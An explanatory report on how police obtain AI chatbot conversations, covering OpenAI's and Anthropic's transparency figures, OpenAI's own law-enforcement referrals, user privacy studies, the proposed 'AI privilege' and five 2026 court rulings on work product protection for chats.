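OpenAI also promises to notify users after a gag order expires. Suppose it receives a warrant with a one-year gag order on March 1, 2026, and hands over the chats two weeks later. The user would hear from OpenAI in March 2027. If prosecutors have charged him by then, his lawyer has probably seen the chats. Otherwise, the notice may be the only way he learns that officers read them. Late notice works only if OpenAI tracks when each order expires, and the company has no obvious way to reach someone who has since closed the account.

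The promise covers demands from governments but not OpenAI's own referrals to the police. Warning a user before reporting him for planning a murder would be foolish, but OpenAI has not promised to tell him afterwards either, even if the police visit, find nothing and leave.

### Reading OpenAI's figures

OpenAI publishes counts of government requests every six months. The table covers four of these periods. The disclosure columns are blank for the most recent one because OpenAI's overview page lists only the number of requests received.

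| Period | Content requests | Data disclosed | Non-content requests | Data disclosed | Emergency requests | Data disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 8 | 6 | 29 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| July–December 2024 | 13 | 10 | 57 | 43 | 1 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 75 | 62 | 224 | 146 | 10 | 1 |
| January–June 2026 | 146 | | 620 | | 28 | |

OpenAI received 794 requests in the first half of 2026, less than one for every million weekly users. That is about 11 times the 71 it received in the second half of 2024. Over roughly the same time, weekly users only about doubled, from somewhat over 400 million to about 900 million. Police have probably learned that the records exist and how to ask for them, although the counts can't confirm this.

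In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in 83 percent of content requests and 65 percent of non-content requests, although its rules for content are stricter. A likely reason is that a judge has already approved the warrant for content, while an officer can send a subpoena for other data with little more than a name or a phone number. The other 35 percent of non-content requests were not necessarily refused, because OpenAI counts requests it rejected together with those that police withdrew or that matched no account.

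Each disclosure also counts once, however much data it contains. If OpenAI persuaded a detective to accept 195 of a suspect's 4,000 conversations, as in the warehouse example, the case would count as one request with data disclosed, just as if it had sent all 4,000. One request can also cover several accounts, and the 146 non-content disclosures covered 307, about two each.

OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests. It may have been strict, or the requests may have been forged, badly explained or about people without accounts. Ten cases are too few to infer what happened to the 28 that followed.

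US law allows companies to publish national security demands only in broad bands. OpenAI reported "0-249" for the second half of 2025, a figure that covers both national security letters and orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The true number could be anywhere from zero to more than three times the number of content requests.

### Anthropic's figures

Police send Anthropic far fewer requests. In the second half of 2024, it received one request, for non-content records, and gave no data. It reported no requests of any kind for the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received two content requests and answered both, and 20 non-content requests, of which it answered seven. It received no emergency requests.

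Anthropic received 22 requests, against OpenAI's 309 in the same six months. Claude's smaller audience probably explains much of the gap. In a survey reported by The Next Web (2026), 44 percent of American adults had used ChatGPT and 6 percent had used Claude. Anthropic also refers police to its business customers, which may help explain why it answered so few non-content requests, but 20 requests are too few to be sure.

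Anthropic's and OpenAI's account figures can't be compared directly. Anthropic's 55 accounts for non-content requests are those police asked about, while OpenAI's 307 are those whose data it disclosed. Anthropic also publishes a useful figure that OpenAI leaves out, the number of preservation requests. It received seven, covering 29 accounts, compared with eight accounts in its content requests.

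When Anthropic last updated its transparency page, on July 23, 2026, it had posted enforcement figures for the first half of the year but not yet its figures on government requests. It banned 11.4 million accounts in those months. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and 42,000 succeeded.

### What the counts leave out

OpenAI's government-request figures exclude the cases the company refers to police itself. On October 30, 2026, it disclosed more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. At that pace, it would make more than 400 in six months, compared with the 146 content requests it received in the first half of the year. OpenAI may now report dangerous users to police more often than police ask it for users' conversations.

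OpenAI wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and, in support, linked to news stories about the Brazilian farmer and a Florida cyberstalking case. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. The farmer's lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police could not tell whether the chatbot had encouraged him or whether he had told it he was joking.

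OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". According to Rijo, the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country. The most informative number would be the share of referrals in which police found a real threat, but OpenAI could publish that only if police told it what they found.

**Bulk requests.** OpenAI would presumably count a warrant to find whoever typed a certain prompt as one content request, just like a warrant for a named suspect's chats. The public knows how fast geofence warrants multiplied only because Google published a separate count of them in 2021.

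Waymo publishes no count of the video it gives police, so the public cannot tell whether it really challenges broad demands. It could publish a yearly count of warrants, court orders and informal requests, and how many it refused, without revealing anything about any passenger or pedestrian.

Other companies already publish some of the missing detail. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft received 190 requests about business customers' accounts. In 96 cases, it rejected the request, had no data or sent the police to the customer, or the police withdrew it. It disclosed content in 45 cases and only non-content data in 49. Oracle (2026) lists administrative subpoenas, grand jury subpoenas and search warrants separately. In *Government Information Requests*, Automattic, which owns Tumblr, describes individual requests it turned down, including one from a Norwegian police department that wanted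 to know in detail why several accounts had been suspended.

The kind of content matters more as chatbots become agents that act for users. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026), which draws on a meeting of the Global Network Initiative, a privacy and free-expression group, reports that an agent connected to someone's email or browser may have access to private messages, screenshots and login credentials. A single "content request" could therefore cover far more than a conversation. The group is preparing a report on how governments and others obtain AI data through legal process.

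### What people say about privacy and what they do

The best evidence that surveillance changes people's behaviour comes from studies of what people did after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the US National Security Agency was collecting data from large internet companies. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found that readership of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism fell by almost 30 percent after the revelations, and that the long-term trend also turned downwards. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker examined Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. Searches fell most for terms that people had rated as both personally embarrassing and likely to interest a government, and the decline included health searches.

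Both studies measured what people did, which is more reliable than asking them. But they used totals, so they could not show who had stopped reading or whether those people found the information elsewhere. The Snowden story also led the news around the world for weeks, while few people have heard of a warrant for chatbot logs.

Most evidence about chatbots is self-reported. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. Of these users, 82 percent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average they doubted that their chats would stay private. Yet 47 percent said they had discussed health with ChatGPT, 35 percent personal finances and 13 percent legal questions.

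Each person in that survey also judged 30 short scenarios in which their chats went to somebody else. The researchers randomly varied the recipient, such as a hospital, a technology company or a government agency, and the purpose, such as advertising or fighting terrorism. Neither made a detectable difference to how people judged the sharing. People objected less if someone had asked for their consent, made the chats anonymous or removed personal details. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may dislike all sharing, though the results might also mean that users don't mind the government more than anyone else. None of the scenarios involved police reading one suspect's chats under a warrant.

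Many users also don't know that police can get their chats. In a June 2026 DuckDuckGo survey of 1,944 American adults, only 25 percent knew that the government can subpoena chats, according to PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots*. DuckDuckGo reported that 32 percent of those who used AI had told it something they kept from close friends, parents or medical professionals. DuckDuckGo sells a private chatbot service, so it benefits from such findings. The survey used an online panel, according to CyberInsider, and people who take online surveys may use AI more than others do.

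*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health, found that knowledge of data practices did not reliably predict protective behaviour, and that the tools companies offered, such as temporary chats, mattered more. Some precautions give little protection against a warrant. In 21 interviews for *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), about a quarter of participants used technical measures such as a VPN, which disguises a user's internet address. A VPN does not hide the identity of a user who has signed in under their own name.

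In *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026), three of 21 participants had cut back on some AI tools or stopped using them because they were unsure about security and privacy. One had stopped signing in to ChatGPT after a data breach. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), nine participants worried that the government could see their questions about reproductive health, including abortion. Others saw little risk in such questions.

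*Disclose with Care* (2026) reports an experiment in which 188 people answered a chatbot's questions on a sensitive topic. Some could then edit the transcript, with or without help from AI, and others could not. People overshared, and those with AI help removed identifying details. The experiment suggests that users will protect themselves if a company makes it easy, but the participants were answering researchers' questions and had no reason to think about the police.

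No published study appears to have measured whether police access changes what people type into a chatbot. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of American adults now use chatbots, and in the same survey 71 percent expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Rising use doesn't settle the question, because people could still avoid asking about abortion, drugs or a violent partner. Developers hold the conversations, so they could find out by comparing the number of such questions before and after a widely reported arrest.

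### Should AI conversations be privileged?

Sam Altman proposed an "AI privilege" in June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the order to preserve its users' deleted chats. He has compared talking to an AI with talking to a lawyer or doctor. The idea also appeals to some researchers. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) argues that people tell chatbots about problems that a professional would have to keep confidential, but have no comparable protection against subpoenas.

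A privilege would protect users much more than a warrant requirement, because it generally keeps a conversation out of evidence however strong the case is. Existing privileges have exceptions. Attorney-client privilege, for example, does not cover a client who wants help with a future crime. If lawmakers copied that exception, police could probably still obtain Darren Zhou's plans to shoot his ex-girlfriend, but not Ryan Schaefer's questions about the cars he had already wrecked.

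The law professor Ira Robbins objects that existing privileges protect a kind of relationship that people don't have with a chatbot. In a passage that Judge Rakoff quoted, Robbins wrote that the privileges require "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and, unlike a chatbot, can face discipline. People also use chatbots for almost everything, so a privilege for every conversation would protect a question about a lawnmower more than a letter to a friend. Executives could also hide their plans from a court by typing them into a chatbot.

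OpenAI would benefit from a privilege as well. Victims' families use chat logs to show what ChatGPT told an attacker, and OpenAI could cite the attacker's privilege to resist their requests. A law could prevent this by giving the privilege only to the user and not applying it in lawsuits against the developer. The comparison to a lawyer also fits OpenAI's practice poorly, because its software scans conversations and its staff send some of them to the police. Therapists may have to report dangerous patients too, but they don't train commercial products on what patients tell them. OpenAI's June policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) does not give the privilege its own heading.

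The most important disagreement is about whether people would stop confiding in chatbots without a privilege. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy. It reasoned that patients would not speak freely without one, so most of the evidence the privilege kept from courts would never have existed anyway. Chatbot users already speak freely without a privilege, which weakens the case for one. A supporter could answer that three quarters of users don't know the police can get their chats and will hold back once they find out, which the Snowden studies make plausible.

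### The 2026 rulings on chats about one's own case

Courts have not created a general AI privilege. In 2026 they considered whether the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit, covers chats that people use to prepare their own legal cases. An opponent can sometimes overcome this protection by showing a substantial need for the material.

On February 10 Rakoff ruled that this doctrine, like attorney-client privilege, did not cover Bradley Heppner's conversations with Claude. The same day, the magistrate judge in Michigan decided *Warner v. Gilbarco* the other way.

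| Case | Who used the chatbot | Protected? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Heppner*, federal court, February | A criminal defendant, without his lawyers' direction | No | The chats were not prepared at a lawyer's request and did not reflect a lawyer's strategy |
| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, federal court, February | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Yes | AI programs are "tools, not persons" |
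| *Morgan v. V2X*, federal court, March | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Yes | A person can expect some privacy even though a company stores the chats |
| *Assini v Hayward*, New York court, June | A defendant without a lawyer | Yes | The judge found the reasoning in *Morgan* persuasive |
| *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, Texas court, June | A non-lawyer, on behalf of a company | Yes | Texas protects material that a party prepares for itself |

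Heppner argued that he had used Claude so that he could talk to his lawyers, and had later given them the results. Rakoff called this a closer question, but held that sharing an unprotected document with a lawyer does not make it privileged. He added that if Heppner had typed anything his lawyers had told him into Claude, he had given up the privilege over that information.

The judges who protected the chats treated an AI company differently. In the Michigan case, Judge Anthony Patti warned that almost no modern draft would be protected if uploading material to an AI service ended its protection, according to Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*. The Texas judge reasoned that people lose work product protection mainly by showing material to an opponent or making it much more likely that an opponent will get it, according to Haynes Boone's *Work Product Protection Can Extend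 to a Litigant’s AI Conversations*. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) explains that he first reviewed the chats privately and that he expressly rejected the result in *Heppner*.

ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn’t Written for ChatGPT*, on a blog for specialists in electronic evidence, attributes the different results to who was using the chatbot and why. A person without a lawyer is acting as their own lawyer, while Heppner had lawyers but acted without them. The Texas case fits this explanation less well because the party was a company.

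*Heppner* is the only criminal case of the five, which is partly why the Colorado judge in *Morgan* distinguished it. That also makes it the closest precedent for a suspect whose chats the police have seized, and the court ruled against the defendant. None of the five rulings would protect someone who confesses to a chatbot on the night of a crime or asks it about an illness, because neither person is preparing for a lawsuit.

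The rulings also give developers a reason to be less frank about police access. Rakoff relied partly on Anthropic's privacy policy in ruling against Heppner. A developer that explains police access clearly, in the chat window as well as in its terms, helps users decide what to type but also gives prosecutors a better argument that the chats were never confidential.
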